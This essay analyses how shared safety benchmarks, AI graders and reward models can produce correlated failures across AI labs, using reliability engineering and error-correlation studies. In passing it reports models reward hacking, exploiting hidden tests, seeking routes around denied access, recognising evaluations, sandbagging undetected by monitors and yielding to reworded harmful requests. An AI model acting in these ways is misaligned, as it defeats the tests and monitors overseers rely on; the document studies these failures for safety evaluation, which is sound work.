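# Systemic risk when every AI lab relies on the same safety evaluations

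## What AI labs share when they test for safety, and when sharing matters

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test each new model before they release it. These tests, called evaluations, check what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users. The lab then decides whether the model is safe to release, and with what precautions. Labs do much of this work on their own, but several of them may also use the same published set of questions, bring in the same outside organisation, or have the same AI model mark the answers. If one of these shared resources misses a danger, dangerous models could pass their tests at several labs at about the same time.

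A monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same model, test or method. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows only one crop. The concern is systemic risk, meaning risk to a whole system that arises from how its parts interact and not only from faults in single parts. *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, defines systemic risk similarly.

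Reinsurance and finance have had this problem for longer, though neither is quite like AI testing. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, rely on software called catastrophe models, and they get much of it from a few vendors. The models simulate disasters such as hurricanes to estimate an insurer's losses and their probabilities. In banking and trading, firms that use the same risk models can end up herding, which means taking the same actions at the same time because they follow the same signals or each other.

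### What happens before a release

Safety testing usually starts inside the lab. Staff run the new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare it with other models. They also do red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to make the model behave badly in order to find its weaknesses. Outsiders may get access and try the same. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and adversarial testing by outsiders, according to its head of product management, Dianne Penn, in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

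The lab then compares the results with its safety framework, a written policy that states which dangers it tests for, the thresholds for each, and what it does when a model crosses one. OpenAI, for example, rated all three models in its GPT-5.6 family "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below "High" for AI self-improvement. It published the ratings in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

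A lab can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models with safeguards matched to each model's capabilities. It planned a general release of a later model, Astra, but initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a smaller group of testers. Anthropic set up Fable 5 so that certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry go to a weaker model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had grown so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. All of these decisions depend on tests that detect dangerous capabilities when a model has them.

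Labs can share benchmarks, outside evaluators, scoring models and safety frameworks. Many benchmarks are public, and any lab can run them. An outside organisation that tests developers' models, such as METR, can work for several developers. Anthropic cites METR's findings to support its low rating of the risk from automated AI research in Claude Fable 5.1. Scoring models include AI graders, often called LLM (large language model) judges, which score another model's answers, and reward models, which learn from preference judgments and produce scores that developers use to train another model. Labs that adopt similar safety frameworks look for the same dangers and stop at similar thresholds.

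### Same test, correlated failure, systemic risk

The most important error in safety testing is a miss, where the test passes a model despite a danger it should have found. The argument that shared tests create systemic risk involves three claims: labs use the same test, their failures are correlated, and the whole system is in danger. Failures are correlated when several safeguards or organisations fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. People who worry about shared tests tend to skip this second claim. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the next is false.

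A safety test that every lab uses can miss a danger at several labs only if several labs have a model with that danger. If only one lab has such a model, the chance of a miss is the same no matter which other labs use the test. A lab that also runs its own tests may well catch what the shared test missed.

Six labs could each write a safety test from scratch and still overlook the same danger. Evidence for this comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested the idea on 27 independently written programs, which failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains that people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard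 places. Two groups repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents in place of people and again found that many failures coincided.

Correlated failures pose a systemic risk when they do more damage together than the same failures would do one at a time, so counting how many labs fail together is not enough to establish that risk. If six labs all fail to notice that their models give poor tax advice, the total harm is probably no more than six times the harm of one such failure. The damage could be greater than that sum if users and governments had no sound model left to switch to, or if one attack worked against every lab's product and responders had to handle all the incidents in the same week.

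If one bad test caused six labs to miss a problem, engineers would call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, treat this as a separate kind of dependent failure from a cascade, in which one breakdown causes the next. The difference affects which evidence is relevant, because much of what people mean by systemic risk in finance is a cascade, with one bank's losses causing losses at another, and a shared AI test does not obviously start one. A bad shared test makes several labs wrong at once, and whether anything spreads from there depends on how their products and customers are connected.

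### Six labs with one danger

A small example shows how much the kind of harm matters. In it, six labs each have a dangerous model, and any test has a 10% chance of missing the danger. When tests are independent, the result of one does not change the odds for another. A lab that uses two tests holds back its model if either finds the danger.

| Arrangement | At least one lab misses | All six labs miss | Expected number of misses |
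|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent tests, one for each lab | 47% | one in a million | 0.6 |
| One test for all six labs | 10% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Two independent tests, each used by three labs | 19% | 1% | 0.6 |
| Two independent tests, both used by every lab | 1% | 1% | 0.06 |

If six labs run independent tests that each have a 90% chance of catching the danger, the chance that all six catch it is 0.9^6, or 53%, so there is a 47% chance that at least one misses it. The chance that all six miss it is 0.1^6, or one in a million. If the labs all rely on a single such test, they either all catch the danger or all miss it, and the chance that they all miss it is 10%.

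Shared and separate tests both average 0.6 misses, but a shared test concentrates them in a rare event where every lab fails at once. With separate tests, at least one lab is quite likely to fail, but it is almost impossible for all of them to fail together.

Sharing a test can therefore lower the risk. If one bad release is enough for disaster, the risk depends on the chance that at least one of the six labs misses the danger, and a shared test cuts that chance from 47% to 10%. A model that would help a small group build a pathogen is plausibly a danger of this kind, because the group needs only one such model, and six labs with six different tests give it six chances of finding one. If harm grows steeply when all the labs fail at once, different tests are safer, because a shared test raises the chance of total failure from one in a million to one in ten.

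If a failure at anything from one to five labs counts as one disaster of fixed size, and a failure at all six counts as some multiple of that, separate tests give an expected harm of about 0.47 disasters and a shared test gives 0.1 times the multiple. Sharing is therefore worse when total failure is more than about 4.7 times as bad as partial failure. The exact threshold is not very important, since it depends on the 10% figure and on there being six labs, but someone who objects to a shared test has to explain why harm at all the labs together would be several times worse than harm at one or two.

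The table also distinguishes diversity between labs, where each lab relies on something different, from diversity within a lab, where each lab uses several independent tests. If three labs use one test and the other three use another, each lab has a 10% chance of a miss. If all six labs use both tests, each lab's chance falls to 1%, and so does the chance that at least one lab misses. That chance of at least one miss is the lowest in the table, even though all six labs do the same thing. If each lab instead used two tests of its own, twelve in all, the chance that all six miss would drop to one in a trillion, but the chance that at least one misses would be 5.9%, higher than with the two common tests.

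Criticism that all labs run the same tests is incomplete without the number of tests and how much they differ. A lab that runs two tests and stops when either flags a model will also stop for more false alarms: if each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, two independent tests together flag almost 10%. Labs with separate tests can get some of the benefit of extra testing without each running every test, but only if they share their results before release. With six independent tests, at least one is nearly certain to catch the danger, and a lab whose own test missed it could look again.

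### Two tests with the same blind spot

All of these figures depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If they fail independently, harm occurs in one in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, harm occurs in 10% of cases, and nine of the ten safeguards add no protection.

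Reliability engineers have a simple formula for the ground in between, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 for machinery with backup parts. It divides the failures of a component into two portions. A fraction β (beta) has a cause in common with the backup and takes out both. The remaining fraction, 1−β, is the component's own bad luck. Applied to two tests that each miss a danger with probability p, the chance that both miss is about

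βp + ((1−β)p)²

The term βp is the chance that the common cause makes both tests fail. The squared term is the chance that both tests fail for separate reasons. Rausand and Lundteigen write the formula for a pair of sensors that run for a long time between inspections, so their version includes constants from averaging over that time. For tests that a lab runs once before a release, the form without those constants is enough.

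With p at 10% and β at 0.5, the chance that both tests miss is 5% plus 0.25%, or 5.25%. The second test nearly halves the risk, while an independent one would cut it tenfold. Further tests with the same weakness reduce it little further. A third brings the chance that all miss to 5.01%, and no number of them can push it below 5%, because the common cause makes them all miss. With only two tests, lowering β to 0.1 cuts the chance to 1.8%. A lab that can afford one more test would do better to choose one unlike those it already has.

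The same correction changes the top row of the table, where six labs each write their own test. If half of each test's misses have a common cause, the chance that at least one lab misses falls from 47% to roughly 30%, but the chance that all six miss rises from one in a million to about one in twenty. Most of the protection against total failure is gone, even though the labs are as diverse as they could be on paper. The model probably overstates this loss a little, because it assumes that a common cause makes every test miss at once. Engineers have alternatives in which a shock can disable only some components. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) uses several of them, but it still relies on a beta factor to make its 31 failure models comparable.

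A β of 0.5 is illustrative, and high by the standards of machinery. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for control systems, yields values between 1% and 10% for sensors, and a checklist from 1987 goes up to 30%. But those figures describe equipment whose designers have worked for decades to keep backups separate. The checklists cover separation, diversity of design, procedures and training, and two AI safety tests from the same small research community probably would not score well on them.

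Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several components to it. For AI tests, a root cause might be that nobody thought of a certain harm. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes how this happens with benchmarks, whose developers fix the list of harms in advance, so that even thorough testing within the list cannot find a harm missing from it. Gaikwad found that when people write to a current model in languages other than English, harms appear that English benchmarks miss. The coupling factor is whatever spreads the omission from one lab to the next, which could be a common benchmark or the habit of testing in English. A shared habit can make two tests miss the same harm even if they have no questions in common.

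Two tests can have a large β without sharing any part. Suppose one danger in five is hard, each test independently misses hard dangers half the time, and both tests catch all the easier ones. Each test then misses 10% of dangers overall. Both miss a quarter of the hard dangers, or 5% of all dangers, which is five times the rate expected if their failures were independent overall. This would be true even if different people wrote the two tests and used no common code. Eckhardt and Lee worked out this effect for software before Knight and Leveson measured it. In Ghanem's version, the chance of a joint failure equals the product of the two separate failure rates plus their covariance, a measure of how far the same cases are difficult for both. In the example, the product is 1% and the covariance is 4%.

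Under IEEE 1012, the usual standard for independent checks on software, checkers should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem argues that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still overlook the same flaws because they license the same AI model or use models trained on much the same text. In Ghanem's view, independence is a property of a pair of checks and has to be measured, not inferred from an organisation chart. Ghanem acknowledges that one central claim, that AI systems which build, defend and attack software fail together across all three jobs, is still a hypothesis.

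Measurements of AI models give some reason to expect a high β wherever one model judges another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. The models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one large collection of results and 60% on another, in each case about double the baseline or more. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. These figures are not values of β, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong together. Still, they make it hard to treat two AI graders as independent.

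Estimating the dependence between two safety tests directly would require planting known dangers in models and counting how often both tests miss them. Dividing that rate by the rate expected if the tests were independent gives a ratio of the kind Ghanem proposes, which is 1 for independent tests and 5 in the example of the hard dangers. The ratio can also fall below 1. If each test has its own hard fifth of dangers, and the two fifths do not overlap, each test still misses 10% overall, but they never miss the same danger. Littlewood and Miller showed for software that deliberate differences in method can achieve this in principle. The overall miss rate is therefore a poor guide for a lab choosing a second test, because a mediocre test that catches what the existing one misses can be worth more than an excellent test with the same gaps.

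## Public safety benchmarks used by every lab

Public benchmarks are the easiest safety tests to share, and a flaw in one affects every lab that relies on its score. Judging by their own reports, the largest labs also have a good deal of other testing to rely on.

### What the labs report

The labs overlap most clearly in the dangers they look for. OpenAI rates its models on biological and chemical risk, hacking and AI self-improvement. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation, as well as malicious use and loss of control. But two labs can test for the same danger with entirely different questions, in which case a bad question in one test doesn't affect the results of the other.

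Some labs test their models on the same biology questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks models to solve practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Anthropic ran it on Claude 4 Opus (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025) and a year later on Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). In 2025, xAI reported a VCT score for Grok 4, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on virology questions from SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the VCT, according to the model's system card. Some developers reported no such tests. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in mid-2025, it listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's model and none for DeepSeek's R1.

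Much of the testing in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses material that other labs do not have. Its Production Benchmarks are conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use. OpenAI introduced them because its models were getting close to full marks on an older set, which could no longer show much progress. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two more internal tests. Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict the results of 21 unpublished biology experiments from seven academics, and EUREKA-Bench tests whether it can develop new methods in computational biology.

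OpenAI uses outside material too. It runs attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist manipulation, and has adapted ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark. It also reports scores on HealthBench, a public test of how well and safely models answer health questions. The table gives examples for three developers.

| Developer | Public or outside benchmarks | Other testing it describes |
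|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gray Swan's attacks, ExploitGym, HealthBench | Production Benchmarks, Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench, attack prompts written by its own models |
| Anthropic | VCT | Internal safety evaluations and red-teaming |
| xAI | VCT (for Grok 4) | Assessments of malicious use, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation |

A serious flaw in the VCT would affect several labs at once. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the labs' other tests would make up for it, because they can't check whether private tests have the same blind spots.

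### From answers to a score

Safety benchmark designers list the harms they care about, write tasks for each, and decide what counts as a bad result. They then run a model on every task and report how often the result was bad.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, is a set of 17 safety benchmarks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one task, in which an AI agent has to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The benchmark counts this as reward hacking, or finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 such scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times.

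A program can check tasks that have one right answer, but an AI grader often scores those that need judgement, and its errors become part of the score. Benchmark designers also have to define bad behaviour. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks measure the share of responses that OpenAI's safety policies allow, so a lab with different policies could score the same responses differently.

Many benchmarks test a model only once on each question, which can hide unreliable behaviour, more so in some models than in others. *CausalDS* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, gave three models ten attempts at each of 45 tasks. On tasks with a pass or fail result, GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same whether it had to succeed in just one of several attempts or in all of them. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the two scores were far apart by the fifth attempt. A lab that looked only at single attempts would overestimate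 the reliability of those two models, but would judge GPT-6 Astra about right.

The difference between one attempt and repeated attempts matters more in safety testing than in a benchmark like *CausalDS*, because an attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-6 Astra hid harmful instructions in material that the model read while doing a task. OpenAI puts the chance that at least one of 15 attempts per scenario worked at 8.5%, against 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, those figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, and both models would look almost perfectly safe on a single try, at 99.4% and 97.9%. The per-attempt figures are rough because real scenarios differ in difficulty, but they show how much risk every lab could miss if all of them scored models on a single attempt.

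### Alarming words

A benchmark can also measure a proxy for danger rather than the danger itself. AdvBench and HarmBench are public collections of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that refusals depend largely on openly alarming words. Removing those words raised the average success rate of harmful requests across ten models from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench.

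This error is shared across labs. All ten models, which come from eight developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, did much worse when the alarming words were removed from the requests. The benchmark also exaggerated the differences between models. On the original AdvBench requests, Grok 4 gave harmful answers 18% of the time and GPT-4o never did, a gap that would look important to anyone choosing between them. Without the alarming words, Grok 4 gave harmful answers 91% of the time and GPT-4o 81%.

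These results call for some caution because several of the models were old by 2026 and an AI grader scored the answers. Golchin and Wetter also work for Labelbox, a data vendor that may benefit if existing datasets look poor. They argue that the labs' private tests probably have the same weakness, since the labs had used those tests to rate the same models reasonably safe. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the results and did not examine the private tests. Some of OpenAI's tests now look for less obvious danger, using conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the intent. OpenAI reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on these tests, though nobody outside the company can check how much harder they are than the public datasets.

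### Leaks and targets

Programs that collect training data for AI models can pick up public benchmarks. If the questions and answers get into the training data, a model can score well by remembering them. Researchers call this contamination. Its effect on safety depends on what the test measures. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology test looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary precautions. But if a model has learned to refuse the exact requests in a public collection, it looks safer than it is, and several labs could miss the danger as a result.

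OpenAI built a private hacking test for Astra because it was concerned about contamination in a public one, ExploitBench. That concern is weaker evidence of contamination than a measured leak would be. Bio-Probe avoids most of this risk by using unpublished results, which models can't have been trained on.

Developers can also optimise for a benchmark without seeing its answers, by learning what the scoring rule rewards. Banks have a similar incentive when a regulator publishes the test they must pass. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, gives points for each useful thing an answer contains, so long answers have more chances to earn them. OpenAI therefore also calculates length-adjusted scores. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The adjustment lowered the scores of five OpenAI models by 3.5 to 5.4 points, and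 GPT-5.5, which wrote the longest answers, lost the most.

Adjusting for answer length changed the ranking on the original HealthBench. GPT-6 Astra came third of the five models on raw scores, at 56.9, behind GPT-5.6 Terra at 58.7 and GPT-5.5 at 58.4. After the adjustment it came first, at 58.3. These figures cover only OpenAI's models and do not show that any lab lengthened answers on purpose. But the scoring rule favours longer answers, so any lab that trained its models to do well on raw HealthBench scores would push them to write more, whether or not the answers were safer.

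A capable model may try to game the scoring without being told to. METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes software tasks where the model used exploits to reveal hidden tests or extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. The final measurement was hard to interpret because it depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. This evidence covers one model on one set of tasks. Other labs' models could exploit the same loopholes if given the same tests, but they would not necessarily do so.

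One defence is to test on material that had no part in training. OpenAI has a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's training to refuse. It took half of them from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. It also built some behaviour tests only after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra. One checks whether a model looks for a way around a barrier, such as a denied access request. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. A public benchmark can offer this kind of evidence only for models that finished training before it came out.

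### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. OpenAI treats it as part of a wider category, metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside its assigned task. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model would need it to deliberately evade monitoring.

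OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, although the two did about equally well on most alignment evaluations. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests, sometimes without mentioning it, and that a similar score from a newer model should be less reassuring because evaluations become more misleading over time.

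Measurements by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, do not show a steady rise in how often models mention being tested. Forkast reports that a GPT-5.5 checkpoint (a saved version of the model) mentioned being in an alignment test in 43% of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%, and GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, in 41.1%. These figures depend on what a model writes while it reasons, so a lower number can mean that the model recognised fewer tests or only that it mentioned them less often. GPT-6 Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning than its predecessor, and OpenAI found that when it instructed the model to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. The experiment does not show that Astra underperforms without being asked to.

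All of these results concern one developer. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models from several developers could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

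Models from different labs share the ability to recognise tests, but how much error this causes in the results is much less certain. Needham and colleagues measured whether models could identify a test, but not whether they behaved better once they had. If they do behave better, a public benchmark is vulnerable to this error, because its questions and discussions of them may be in every lab's training data. OpenAI's simulated deployments should be harder to recognise. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra work through more than 54,000 coding tasks based on its employees' use of its coding tool, and found about half as many serious problems as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Another lab can copy the method, but it would need its own records of real work.

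### What a common benchmark makes possible

Private tests make comparison difficult, even within one company. OpenAI warns readers not to compare its latest scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. A common benchmark lets customers and regulators compare different labs' models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Although Gray Swan also worked with OpenAI on the tests of GPT-6 Astra, a gap that large is hard to dismiss, and it counts against the idea that all the labs' models have the same weaknesses.

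Outsiders can also find faults in a benchmark when its questions are public. AdvBench's 520 requests are open to anyone, and Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of them were nearly identical to others in the set. A model that handles one such request properly will probably handle its near-copies too, and so gets credit several times for the same behaviour. Only OpenAI can check whether its Production Benchmarks have similar faults.

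Running an existing benchmark costs a small developer far less than writing a good one. If a lab would otherwise test nothing, even a flawed shared test makes it less likely to miss a safety problem. The danger is greater when a lab drops a good test of its own because the shared one seems sufficient.

MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, intended AILuminate as a common standard for testing the safety of products built on language models. Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren (2025) present version 1.0 in *AILuminate*, with co-authors from NVIDIA, Meta, Google DeepMind, Qualcomm and many universities. Few labs could gather that range of people for a private test, but if all these co-authors overlook a harm, fewer experts remain elsewhere who might notice it.

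The benchmark's history gives some idea of how many faults such a group can find. While producing version 0.5, released in 2024, the developers found a series of problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for version 1.0. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), many more problems came to light over the following months, including some that nobody had yet found a way to fix. Everyone who relied on the benchmark was exposed to those problems, but they can all use the published list to see which gaps their own tests need to cover.

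## AI models as graders: shared judges and reward models

Two labs can write entirely different safety tests and still share a weakness if the same AI model grades the answers. Developers also train models on scores from other models, so a grader's mistake can change how the new model behaves.

### How an AI grader works

An AI grader is usually an ordinary language model prompted with the original question, the answer and a rubric that describes good and bad answers. The grader outputs a verdict, such as "safe" or "harmful", or a number on a scale, and a program averages the results. Some prompts also include an expert's correct answer, so the grader only has to compare the two answers. Without one, the verdict depends on what the model learned in training. A grader that can't determine whether a set of laboratory instructions would work may mark them as harmless.

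Public leaderboards also use AI graders. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) names three: Arena-Hard-Auto, AlpacaEval 2.0 and AidanBench. Language models tend to favour their own answers, so these leaderboards don't rank the model used as the grader. That helps only if the grader treats all other models alike. Graders can also favour long answers, or an answer because of its position in the prompt. Human markers sometimes have the same biases, but two labs are less likely to hire the same people than to use the same AI grader.

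### How a reward model learns

A reward model learns from choices between answers. A person or an AI model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer collects many thousands of these choices. The reward model then gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices well. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, where s_A and s_B are the scores of answers A and B:

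P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.30), or a 77% chance that the person picks A. Training widens the gap a little if the person picked A, but narrows it with a push more than three times as strong if they picked B, because the predicted chance of that choice was only 23%.

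This formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A reward model can therefore rank one answer above another without showing whether either is safe enough.

The developer then trains a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This step can turn a small error in the choices into a large one. Suppose people preferred a confident answer to an equally accurate cautious one 60% of the time. The formula gives a score gap of 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the confident answer over the cautious one by e^(gap ÷ penalty weight), which is about 58 for a weight of 0.1.

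A chatbot that gave the confident answer half the time would then give it 98% of the time. If a second lab used the same reward model on a chatbot that started at 20%, that chatbot would end up at 94%. Real training stops short of this ideal, and the result depends heavily on the penalty. But two chatbots that differed a lot at the start can end up with nearly the same habit because their developers used the same reward model.

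### Reuse in open models

Developers of open models reuse preference data. UltraFeedback is a public 2023 collection of answers scored by GPT-4. Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr-7B, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to train Tülu 2. Both used direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the chatbot itself and needs no separate reward model.

The first version of UltraFeedback mistakenly gave many answers an overall score of 10 when they should have had a 1. They were among 2,628 answers with a score of 10, about 1% of the total. Its developers corrected the scores at the end of December 2023, after both models had come out. Argilla, a data company, had noticed that some of the top scores came with harsh written comments. It trained a model similar to Zephyr on different scores from the same collection, which did only slightly better on AlpacaEval. The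 error reached at least two organisations' training data but probably did little damage.

The leading labs mostly do not disclose their internal reward models or preference data, so outsiders can't tell whether two labs buy data from the same supplier or train on scores from the same model. UltraFeedback is evidence of reuse among open models, but not of the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A large lab can use its own models as graders, but how much this protects it depends on how often separately built models make the same mistakes.

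### Different models, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* is the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

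Having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and by 2.2 on Helm. The researchers' estimates imply that agreement was about 13.5 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on Hugging Face when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A lab that buys its grader from another company therefore removes one source of shared error, but it may add a bigger one if it also picks the most accurate grader available.

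Matching errors can distort a grade. Suppose a grader knows the right answer to 80 of 100 questions, each with four options, and marks other models against its own answers. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 5 that the grader gets wrong, and both are wrong on 15. The grader correctly accepts 55 answers and wrongly rejects 5. If the two give the same wrong answer on a third of those 15 questions, the rate expected by chance, the grader also accepts 5 wrong answers and the score is 60, which happens to be correct. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of them, the grader accepts 9 wrong answers and the score is 64.

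A stronger model might answer 90 questions correctly, including 12 that the grader gets wrong, and make 8 errors on questions the grader also gets wrong. With the same 60% match, the grader would give it a score of about 83. The true gap between the two models is 30 points, but the grader's scores differ by only 19.

When researchers used each developer's leading model as the grader on Helm, the graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Overstating accuracy is the more worrying error in safety testing, because it gives a weak model credit for mistakes that the grader shares.

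A third dataset comes closer to several organisations making the same decision. Twenty models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. In a simulated job market, each firm picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75^20) if the firms had chosen independently. The firms' decisions were therefore far from independent, even though they used different models. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the firms were right to agree.

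### Graders prefer similar models

The Helm comparison treated a grader's own answers as the answer key. Goel and colleagues had graders read and mark other models' written answers. They needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, since two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. They call theirs CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

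CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, assuming each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a value of 1 means they always agree.

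The experiment used nine graders, 39 other models and 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each grader. Each grader then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

All nine graders gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this arose because more accurate models were also more similar to the graders, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the grader. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher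 on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

Leaving the grader out of a leaderboard doesn't remove this bias, because closely related models remain. The effect of similarity was generally weaker for larger graders, so the bias may be smaller for labs that grade with their best model. The researchers note that they found only a correlation. To establish a cause, they would have to make a model less similar to its grader without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

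Across 130 models, similarity as measured by CAPA also rose with accuracy, even when the researchers compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers. If the trend has continued, the best current models would be poorer checks on each other than their separate origins suggest. This is an extrapolation, because all the models compared date from early 2025 or before.

### Bad questions and tempting answers

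Both of these measures exclude the agreement that arises because better models are more often right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and CAPA subtracts the agreement that accuracy would produce.

Faulty questions are a more serious problem. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, and the key is wrong for 30 of them. Two strong models are both wrong on 30 other questions, and their answers match on 10 of those, as expected by chance. Both also answer the 30 faulty questions correctly, so their measured agreement is 40 out of 60, or 67%, although their real errors are no more alike than chance. For two weak models that are both wrong on 300 questions, the same 30 faulty questions would raise the figure from 33% to only 39%.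 A bad answer key could therefore make errors seem to converge as models improve.

Both leaderboards draw on MMLU, a large public test of knowledge. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of its questions contain an error of some kind. These errors are enough to exaggerate the trend among the most accurate models, but they can't explain most of the overall agreement, because many of the models were wrong on far more than 6.5% of questions. Every pair of models on Hugging Face, including the weakest, agreed more than chance would predict.

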